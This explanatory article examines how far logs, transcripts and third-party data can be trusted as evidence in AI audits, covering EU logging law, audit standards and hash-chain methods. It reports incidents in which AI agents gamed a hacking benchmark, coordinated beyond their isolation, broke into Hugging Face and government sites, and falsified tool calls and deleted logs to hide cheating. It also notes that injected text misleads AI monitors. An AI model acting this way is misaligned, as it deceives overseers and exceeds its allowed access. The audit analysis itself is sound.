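# Reliability of logs and third-party data sources as evidence in AI audits

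## What an AI audit uses as evidence and who controls it

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, against criteria set beforehand. The criteria may come from a law, a contract, a technical standard or a company's statement about its own product. For example, an auditor may check whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants more often than younger ones with the same qualifications, or whether a person really approved every payment made by a piece of software. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports how far the system meets them.

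Audits are customarily divided by the auditor's relationship to the organisation. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on logging that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated for comment, uses this division. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with an interest in the organisation examines it. Independent certification firms and government agencies conduct third-party audits.

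Hardly any of these auditors were present when the system acted, so they work from records. Most of the records come from the audited party, which means the organisation whose AI system is under audit and also the system itself, if it can write its own records. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, since the company under audit keeps the ledgers. AI audits differ in that the system being examined may write some of the evidence.

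A deployed AI system usually involves several organisations. A consensus report from a scientific meeting in Singapore (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents, and describes responsibility for those agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. The records tend to be spread across the same groups.

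### From a request to a stored log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that uses an AI agent, a system built around a language model that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The firm's agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails files to people.

When an employee types a request into a chat window, it goes to the harness, the software that runs the agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its transcript. A log is a record of events written while a system runs, and a transcript is the log of one agent's run, with its messages, tool calls, tool outputs and sometimes its reasoning. The harness builds a prompt from the request, the firm's standing instructions and the conversation so far. It may also use retrieval, which means fetching documents when the question is asked and adding them to the prompt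 for the model to use in its answer. The harness then sends the prompt to the model, which often runs on the servers of a separate company, the model provider.

The model returns text, which may include a tool call, a structured request to email a particular file to a particular address. The model cannot send the email itself, so the harness reads the call, runs the mail program and passes the result back to the model, which may then make another tool call. This can repeat many times before the employee sees an answer. Meanwhile, a logging component writes entries to a store, and an auditor may get a copy months later.

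Several systems can record the same request. In Zhao's firm, the agent keeps a log, and an authorization server, which issues permissions, records what a signed-in person has approved. Every outgoing email must also pass through a mail gateway, which logs each delivery and a hash of the attachment. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The model provider may well keep its own log of the requests it served.

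The draft logging standard says that entries may come from the system, its components, its users or outside observers, and that the logging component may sit inside or outside the AI system. It also lists filtering and redaction among that component's ordinary tasks, so a stored log may be an edited record of events even if no one has tampered with it.

### The main kinds of evidence and their writers

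Logs are only one of the things an auditor may have to rely on.

| Evidence | Who writes it | Who else can affect what the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and transcripts | The harness or another logging component, usually under the operator's control | The agent, if its permissions reach the log files; the company hosting the machines |
| Answers from an interface, in reply to the auditor's test questions | The live system, at the moment of asking | The operator or model provider, who can change the system or treat the auditor's account differently |
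| Company datasets, such as past decisions or training data | The audited party's staff and software | Whoever chooses the extract |
| Purchased personal data | Data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell it | The brokers' own suppliers |
| Copies of web pages used in training or retrieval | The authors of the pages, and whoever runs the program that copies them | Anyone able to edit or publish a page that the program will visit |

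Audits for discrimination use purchased data because they need some estimate of attributes such as ethnicity, which many companies never ask applicants or customers about. When auditors collect answers through a system's interface, they can choose the questions, but the audited party may be able to tell who is asking.

Auditors also read configuration files and documentation, which need separate handling. In Zhao's case, the agent's list of tools shows that it may email any address, and the configuration includes an approval step. These records establish what the agent was able to do in March, but not which emails went out.

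### Four questions about any record

A record can fail in four ways, and it helps to ask about them separately:

- Did it come from the stated source?
- Is it unchanged since its writer made it? (integrity)
- Did the events in it happen? (occurrence)
- Are all the events of the relevant kind there? (completeness)

Suppose the document agent sent four emails with attachments to outside addresses in March, but its log records only three. The log has a valid signature made with the agent's key, so it came from the agent. An outside party took a dated copy of the log's latest hash at the end of March, and the hash still matches, so nobody has changed the log since. The mail gateway delivered all three logged emails, so those events happened. The log therefore passes the checks for source, integrity and occurrence, but it is incomplete, and an auditor who examined only the log would not discover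 the missing email.

Zhao's own version of this example is messier and probably closer to real audits. The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the signed log holds only three. The log's signatures verify, but no outsider holds a copy of any hash, so the operator could have rewritten and re-signed the whole log. People also use the account, so a person may have sent the fourth email. Or the agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed logging, or the log may have dropped the entry. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's record of which program connected to it, identifies the sender.

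Zhao proves that the problem with completeness is general by comparing two hypothetical histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it then sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. Such a rule can therefore never soundly establish that every email had approval.

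The claim that "a person approves every external email" is easier to refute than to confirm. An auditor can refute it with one email in the gateway's log that is clearly the agent's and has no matching entry in a complete record of approvals. To confirm it, the auditor needs records that would have exposed any exception. Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent writers are accurate. Each assumption is unsafe for at least one source in the table above.

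### What financial auditors already knew

Occurrence and completeness come from financial auditing. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 315, which covers how auditors identify where accounts may be wrong, treats them as separate assertions. A company may record sales that never took place, which is a failure of occurrence, or leave debts off the books, which is a failure of completeness.

Auditors test for occurrence by picking an entry in the books and looking for the document behind it. They test for completeness in the opposite direction, starting from an independent source, such as a confirmation from a third party, and looking for the entry. Zhao points out that an agent's log has no such independent source by default, because only the agent records each action. Somebody has to set up a second record of the same events, written by a party or process that the audited party does not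 control.

ISA 500, a companion standard on audit evidence, treats evidence from independent sources outside the company as generally more reliable than the company's own, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as generally more reliable than evidence obtained through somebody else. The standard allows for exceptions. An outside source may lack knowledge of the subject or may not actually be independent, and internal records are more reliable when the company has good controls over how it produces them.

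The general preference for independent evidence has important exceptions in AI audits. A data broker's entry for a person's ethnicity may be a guess from their surname, and a stranger may have written a public web page last week. The operator's own transcript may be the only record of the exact prompt the model received, so an auditor cannot simply discard it in favour of a more independent source.

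Independence also depends on who counts as the audited party. In Zhao's case, one team in the firm exports the approval log and the IT department exports the gateway log. Those records are independent of the agent and the team that runs it, but not of the firm. If the firm's management is suspected of wanting to hide something, all the records in the case come from the party under suspicion.

### Who could have falsified it

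It is useful to set out the possible adversaries as a ladder, roughly by how deep in the machinery each one sits.

The agent has the least control over the evidence. It can misreport its work in its final message, and it can edit or delete log entries if its permissions allow it. The operator, the organisation that runs the system day to day, has more control. Its administrators can switch logging off temporarily, edit entries later, or export only the weeks that look good. A company that hosts the operator's machines has much the same access. The model provider controls what happens behind the interface. It could report that one version of a model answered when another did, or produce records of an exchange that never took place.

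An outside data supplier, such as a broker, has no access to the running system but sells records that the system or the auditor depends on. An outsider who plants data may need only the ability to publish a web page. Security researchers call this poisoning, which means placing material in a data source so that a system that trains on it or reads it behaves as the attacker wants. The hardware maker is at the other extreme. The strongest technical checks available rely on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the code it is running, and a dishonest or compromised manufacturer could undermine all of them.

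An adversary's position on this ladder is a poor guide to how hard they are to stop. Someone who plants a false web page has almost no access, yet even a perfect log would not stop them. It would correctly record when the system fetched the page, but not that the page was false.

Many gaps in logs arise without an adversary. In another part of Zhao's case, an hour of the authorization server's log is lost during a storage migration, and an email from that hour has no approval on record. Zhao argues that an auditor would be wrong to report a policy violation, since the approval may have existed. The lost log is a separate finding about record-keeping.

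### Four grades of evidence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) turns part of this ladder into a scale from 0 to 3, which grades a record by the strongest adversary whose tampering it would reveal.

| Grade | The record | Tampering it reveals | Tampering that can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own narrative or report | None | Any |
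| 1 | Ordinary logs under the provider's control | Edits by the agent | Edits by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a log whose latest hash an outside witness holds | Also later edits by the operator, host or provider | Records that the provider fabricated before committing them to the log |
| 3 | Records produced inside attested execution | Also fabrication before commitment | Compromise of the hardware or of the keys behind its signatures |

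By definition, each grade reveals everything the grade below it reveals and more. Nobody has yet measured this on real systems, and a study with deliberately injected faults remains future work. Grade 1 also depends on keeping the log out of the agent's reach, since otherwise the log cannot be relied on to reveal the agent's edits. If the agent can overwrite the harness's files, what looks like a provider log is little better evidence than the agent's narrative.

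An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record that its conclusion needs. Evidence made up of ten attested records and one ordinary provider log gets grade 1 if the audit opinion would not hold without that log. Ghanem and Al-Bander also score who controls the auditor and how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system. The whole audit gets the lowest of these two scores and the evidence grade, so an audit by a regulator's own auditor gets grade 0 if it relies on the agent's narrative.

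The scale grades evidence separately from the auditor's level of access. Some auditors can only send questions to an interface, while others may inspect the model's weights and internal files. More access gives the auditor more to examine, but files that the audited party could have altered without leaving a trace stay at grade 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander state that a high grade does not show that evidence is complete. They give the example of a company that sells verification services and applied their grades to its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read them only in part. For 74 of these, reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument would read. The hash of a page cut off in this way is correct, but it covers only the beginning of the page, even if the company signs it, has it witnessed and produces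 it inside attested hardware.

Under this proposal, every important record carries three declarations beside its grade: whether the observation ran to the end, what population the record came from, and what the writer excluded and why. If the declarations are missing, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what was observed. The declarations help with honest mistakes but do less against an audited party willing to lie in them, so in that case the auditor needs a second record.

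The scale has no separate row for data suppliers or people who plant web pages, because the grades measure whether somebody falsified the record of what a system did, and these adversaries falsify its inputs. An auditor who needs to know whether a broker's data is accurate has to test the data itself.

### What EU law requires of logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, which Annex III lists. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market the "provider", and the organisation that uses it the "deployer", so the provider is not necessarily the company that made the underlying model.

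Article 12 requires a high-risk system to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the product after its sale, or to the deployer's own monitoring. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. The audited party is therefore the legal custodian of the evidence, and it may have lawfully deleted the relevant entries if a person complains seven months after the event.

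Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that Article 12 of the Act does not require logs to reveal tampering, so a grade 1 log can satisfy it. Zhao adds that the article does not specify which records are needed to settle a given claim or who should write them. A firm could therefore comply fully and still be unable to show that a person approved every email.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These logs must record the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not record input that led to no match, so an auditor with only the minimum log could look for wrong matches but could not estimate how many people the system missed.

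None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from August 2026 for most Annex III uses and from August 2027 for Annex I products. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### The logging standards

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act, CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks that it reflects the law, and a reference in the EU's Official Journal then gives it "presumption of conformity". This means authorities will presume that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers.

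ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on AI system logging, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it for the purposes of the AI Act. Under the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an organisation chooses which events to log according to risk and must explain and justify its criteria in its technical documentation. This is a reasonable way to keep logs manageable, but it lets the audited party decide what a complete log would contain. An auditor therefore has to examine the criteria before checking the entries.

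CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 text of prEN 18229-1, defines traceability as being able to reconstruct how a system was functioning from the logs it generated automatically. The definition does not cover logs written by anyone else. The draft goes beyond the six-month minimum for keeping logs in one case, where a possible harm is irreversible. The provider must then keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

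It also uses "integrity" in a wider sense than the one above, following an older information-security standard that defines it as "accuracy and completeness". Engineers who talk about log integrity often mean only that nobody has altered the entries. A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, can support that claim, but not the claim that the entries are accurate and complete. An auditor who reads that a product protects "log integrity" should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

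ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 are both late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up their work for the Act (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 was at public enquiry. According to Zhao, by late September ISO/IEC 24970 had been at the final-draft approval stage since 28 August, and prEN 18229-1 was still "under approval". The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 lists a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, six months before the first logging duties begin, and the Commission can start its review only after publication.

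## How logs lose or misstate events

An event in an AI system goes through five stages before an auditor can use it as evidence. Software must detect the event (capture), turn it into an entry (writing) and keep the entry (storage). Someone then selects the entries that the auditor will receive (export), and a person or a program interprets them (reading). An event can be lost or misstated at any stage, and the auditor often cannot tell at which one it happened. For example, an email that no logger detected leaves the same gap as an email whose entry an administrator deleted.

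### Capture

Logging software records only what passes through the part of the system where its developers put it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that searches and summarises a company's documents, should leave an entry in the company's audit log whenever it opens a file for someone. In August 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported that Copilot could summarise a file while the log showed no access to it. Employees could cause this by wording a request in a certain way, and Korman thought it had also happened by chance. Michael Bargury, another security researcher, had described the problem about a year earlier.

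Microsoft fixed the fault that month and, according to Korman, decided not to notify customers. The fix could not restore the entries that Copilot had failed to log. If a company investigated whether an employee took client files to a competitor in spring 2025, the log might show no access to files the employee had read through Copilot. An auditor unaware of the fault would probably count that in the employee's favour.

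### Writing

Sometimes software detects an event but writes an incomplete or incorrect entry. Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss an example, the cut-off web pages in the verification company's register. Eight of the 82 excluded addresses had arrived in compressed form, so their truncated data exceeded the instrument's reading limit once the software unpacked it. An auditor who looked for cut-off pages by searching for records of exactly the maximum length would have missed those eight.

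The company's choice of what to record also affected which changes its log captured. In 4,734 observations, the company found 298 pages whose hash had changed between visits. The byte count had stayed the same for 294 of them, so a log of page sizes alone would have missed nearly 99% of the changed pages.

An entry can also be false when it is written, because the system under audit controls what the logger receives. The logger works as intended but records something that did not happen. Some of OpenAI's agents produced false entries this way in July 2026, in an incident that outside investigators later examined.

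### Storage

A log can lose entries even after software has captured and written them correctly. From 2 to 19 September 2024, a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring programs left some customers with incomplete security logs, including records of sign-ins. According to Microsoft's review, the program kept collecting events and saving them on the local machine but stopped sending them to the central store. Restarting the program fixed the problem, and it then uploaded the events it had saved. On machines that ran too long without a restart, the local space filled up and new entries permanently overwrote the oldest ones.

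An auditor can't tell from a log alone whether a period without entries was quiet or went unrecorded. Microsoft told affected customers about the gap in its logs, so they could at least mark those weeks as unknown. Without such a notice, an auditor might report that there were no suspicious sign-ins when the log could not have shown any.

People also delete stored log entries on purpose, and an AI agent with access to the files may do the same. Routine cleanup removes entries when their retention period ends.

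### Export and reading

Auditors rarely get direct access to the log store. Usually an employee of the audited party runs a search and hands over the results, so a wrong date range or a badly chosen search term can leave out most of the relevant records. A dishonest employee can leave them out deliberately in the same way, and the resulting file would look the same as one produced by an honest mistake.

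The main problem in reading logs is that a busy system can produce far more text than people can read, so auditors increasingly ask AI systems to read it. Much of the text comes from outside sources, such as users, web pages and other agents. Text in a log can mislead an AI reviewer, which may mistake it for an instruction or accept the writer's account of events. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, injected text that takes over an agent also tends to mislead a monitor built on the same family of models.

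Adding more AI readers of the same kind helps less than adding independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the effect with a formula from survey sampling. If *n* readers tend to miss the same things, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, they count as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent readers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten readers count as about 1.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would count as only two. The 0.5 is illustrative, since nobody has measured how strongly an AI auditor's errors correlate with those of the system it audits.

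### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Its developers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange over 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

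METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had already argued that outsiders should investigate incidents like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

OpenAI agreed to an outside assessment. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They published their results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They got some of what METR had asked for, including in-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents'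 raw reasoning. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They also could not study its training, which was outside the agreed scope.

### Finding out how much was missing

The investigators' picture of the incident changed a good deal as OpenAI gave them more data.

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators could establish |
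|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 285; a partial and then a full copy of the main message board | Too uncertain about completeness for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts | Most of the relevant activity was missing from them |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | The records covered slightly over 90% of activity on the board, and some contained falsified passages |

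OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a sensible way to find the break-in, but it left out agents that spent their time on other things. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data. They also offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap, and OpenAI accepted because assembling the data would take substantial extra time.

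To measure the gap, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and concluded that the 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the activity. It then used a much simpler selection rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the board. There were almost 1,200 of these, some of which the investigators already had.

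When the investigators repeated their test on the larger set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. They could match another six to an agent in the set but not to a recorded action, in most cases because the transcript ended too early or a reset had wiped that part. They could not trace the last message at all. The sample was small, but it let them estimate completeness without relying on OpenAI's assurance. The test could not reveal agents that never wrote on the board.

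### The falsified transcripts

The agents had worked out how to compute their flags without breaking into the target programs. They concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the flag by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag, but many of them put a lot of work into making their transcripts look legitimate.

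At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents successfully falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed one command when the machine had run another. In financial recordkeeping, this is called a failure of occurrence. Signing or hashing the transcripts would only have preserved the false passages along with the rest.

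The investigators could recognise these falsified passages because parts of the transcript contradicted each other. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. The recorded output was "SPOOFTEST", and it came back immediately. The agent then wrote in its reasoning that the test had worked. Agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, and their preparations for the falsification were also visible. Every case the investigators found was a small test that was easy to spot once somebody looked at it.

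Finding the passages was harder. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and the investigators noticed them only during follow-up work on the third visit. They then searched every transcript specifically for tampering and found the 96. Even that search missed some cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the main message board, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%.

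Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents falsified more important passages without leaving any sign, since tampering that worked well enough would be invisible in the transcript. They think this unlikely because the tests they saw were crude, far from a falsification that erases its own traces, and they would expect to have found some cases in between. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that they would have found such cases with the searches they ran.

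The agents had less success with existing entries. Many wanted to remove the evidence that they had seen a flag too early, and some edited or deleted log files on the machines they were using. This did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which it had collected through a separate mechanism. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier part of its actual transcript.

### Gaps that nobody intended

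Most of the missing data had ordinary causes. The agents' environments sometimes reset, which erased the latest part of the transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the resets removed 3 to 4% of the activity from after the agents found the message board. An unknown share of transcripts also stopped early.

Agents were already leaving each other messages in June, and their heavy use of the software store caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated and, as a security measure, switched to a fresh copy of the store two days later. OpenAI said this erased all the earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, so they could say little about how the agents first learned to communicate.

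The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a website's reply. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one and predicting it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The known times tended to cluster together, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. The estimates are good enough to order events over a day, but they would be poor evidence of whether a particular message came before a particular action if the two were only a minute apart.

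Agents may have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July they had obtained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues consider it unlikely that this changed much, because the agents had little reason to do it and none of the earlier attempts the researchers saw had succeeded. However, Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from those last days to check this against.

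### AI systems as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process). The three investigators could not read more than a thousand transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided free use of the model, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it.

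The investigators caught some serious errors. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was.

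GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught it. They believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

People misread the records too. For most of the investigation, the team thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

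Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early accounts, including The Decoder's, described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. The agents' own words support Wijk and colleagues' conclusion, but the figures behind it are weaker evidence. An AI reader classified the main motive of 100 agents as learning about the scorer in about 60% of cases and finding solutions or other agents' work in about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

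### Scope, redaction and the critics

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. These limits left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The investigators also could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

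The investigators were free to describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what their report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment apart from free use of the model.

Most criticism concerned these terms. Critics argued that a company under investigation should not choose which weeks outsiders may examine, particularly when the agents had begun to coordinate before those weeks. One thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they realised this. Others objected that a model involved in the attack had done most of the reading, so the method would fail when AI systems cover for each other, which is when it matters most. Some rejected the word "independent" because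 OpenAI could edit the text and would decide whether to invite METR back.

The investigators concede much of this. They list the excluded topics and call their reliance on AI readers a serious limitation, but argue that they could not otherwise have completed an investigation of this size in the time available. On independence, they write that they knew a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

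That is an unusually frank admission, though readers still cannot see which decisions it affected. The objections do little to weaken the main finding that hundreds of agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. They matter more for claims that something did not happen. For example, the report found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive people, but this finding depends on the AI readers having noticed such signs, and the same AI readers had overlooked the falsified tool calls.

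In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

### An investigation without access to the logs

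Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, had no access to OpenAI's records when it investigated other OpenAI agents. In late September 2026, after reports that agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations, its team spent 48 hours reconstructing the agents' activity from public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 October, reports the results.

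The agents seem to have started with ordinary research tasks, such as collecting Australian prescription statistics. When they could not get the data, they sent requests through public web services, some of which kept records that anyone can read. Asymmetric also used web archives. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the activity involved 55 websites between March and September and that most of the data the agents collected was public.

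These records showed what the agents had tried more reliably than what they had obtained. One archived request to a US Department of Education database could have made the database return more rows than it should. Majid and colleagues could confirm the attempt but not that any extra data came back. They found that agents had reached a test version of an Australian government health site and received data from it, all of it public as far as they knew. In other cases, the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data.

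The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) reported the findings as a cover-up, but added that Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents meant to hide anything. Records can also disappear for other reasons. In June, an agent posted on a public wiki asking for help with the prescription data, and a wiki administrator later deleted the page. Asymmetric could read the message only because somebody had kept a copy.

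The operators of the affected websites may have server logs that show what their systems sent out, but Asymmetric worked only from public data and did not have those logs.

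## What hash chains, signatures and outside timestamps prove

Cryptographic methods that go back to the 1990s can reveal edits and deletions in a stored log. They require little computation, and their guarantees are exact but narrower than the phrase "tamper-proof log" suggests.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function, written H, always gives an output of the same length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a year of logs. Log designs rely on collision resistance, which means that finding two different inputs with the same hash should take more computing power than anybody has. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs.

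If the entries in a hash chain are *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and so on, the rule is

*L*ᵢ = H(*L*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *L*₀ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. Suppose a log holds three emails and somebody changes the recipient of the second. The stored *L*₂ no longer matches the entry. If the culprit replaces *L*₂ with the right value for the altered entry, *L*₃ stops matching, because *L*₂ went into it. The last hash therefore depends on every entry in the log and on their order.

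*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that keeps a hash chain for AI workflows, so that a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the documents and model outputs behind it. Nakrani tested it on 2,000 altered logs, 500 for each of four kinds of change: editing an entry, swapping two entries, deleting an entry and inserting a forged one. The check caught all 2,000 changes.

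AuditWeave detected the simulated tampering because of how hash chains are constructed, as Nakrani points out, and the simulated attacker made little effort to avoid detection. Someone who can write to the file can change an entry and recompute every later hash, and the chain will still verify. Based on AuditWeave's timings, rebuilding a log of 100,000 entries this way would take about four seconds. Removing entries from the end is even easier because the remaining entries still form a valid chain, so the entries deleted in the test presumably had others after them. Nakrani acknowledges that the library cannot by itself detect someone who controls the storage and recomputes the chain, and leaves the remedy to future work.

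### Signatures

The signer makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this data. An intruder without the key can no longer rebuild the chain with valid signatures, but the operator usually holds the signing key for its own logs and can sign a new chain as easily as it signed the old one.

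In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a way to limit the damage when an intruder gets the key. The logging machine starts with a secret that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, it computes the next secret from the current one with a one-way function and erases the current one. An intruder who takes over the machine on Friday finds Friday's secret but cannot compute Thursday's from it, so cannot alter Thursday's entries undetected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for the logs of AI agents, likewise protects only entries made before a break-in.

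This helps against an agent that gains access to its own log halfway through a run, but does little against an operator who planned to cheat from the start, because the operator could have kept a copy of the first secret.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, an auditor also needs every later entry. This is awkward if the auditor needs only one email and the rest of the log contains other people's data. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing entries in pairs.

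With eight entries, the software first hashes each one to get *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then combines them in three rounds:

- *a* = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), *b* = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄), *c* = H(*h*₅ ‖ *h*₆), *d* = H(*h*₇ ‖ *h*₈)
- *p* = H(*a* ‖ *b*), *q* = H(*c* ‖ *d*)
- root = H(*p* ‖ *q*)

The root serves the same purpose as the last hash in a chain. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes *h*₄, *a* and *q*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *b*, combines *a* with *b* to get *p*, and combines *p* with *q*. If the result equals the root, the entry was in the log that produced the root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, needs twenty hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

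A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the auditor recorded the root H(*p* ‖ *c*) when the log had six entries, where *p* is the hash covering the first four entries and *c* is the hash covering the next two. The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies *p*, *c* and the hash covering the two new entries, *d*. The auditor checks that H(*p* ‖ *c*) gives the old root and that H(*p* ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*)) gives the new one. If both match, the first six entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

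Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach designed efficient logs of this kind in 2009. *Right to History* (2026) proposes applying them to the actions of AI agents, and cites Crosby and Wallach's result that a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 KB of proof. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Website owners can use it to discover false certificates that others have obtained in their site's name.

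A hash tree or chain protects only what the software puts into the hash. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that originally hashed the contents of each evidence file but not its name, so someone could have renamed April's approvals as March's without changing the root hash. Newer versions also hash the file's path. The tool's verification command, unless run with a certain option, confirms only that a checkpoint is internally consistent. An auditor should therefore find out what a "pass" from such a tool covers.

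### Outside witnesses

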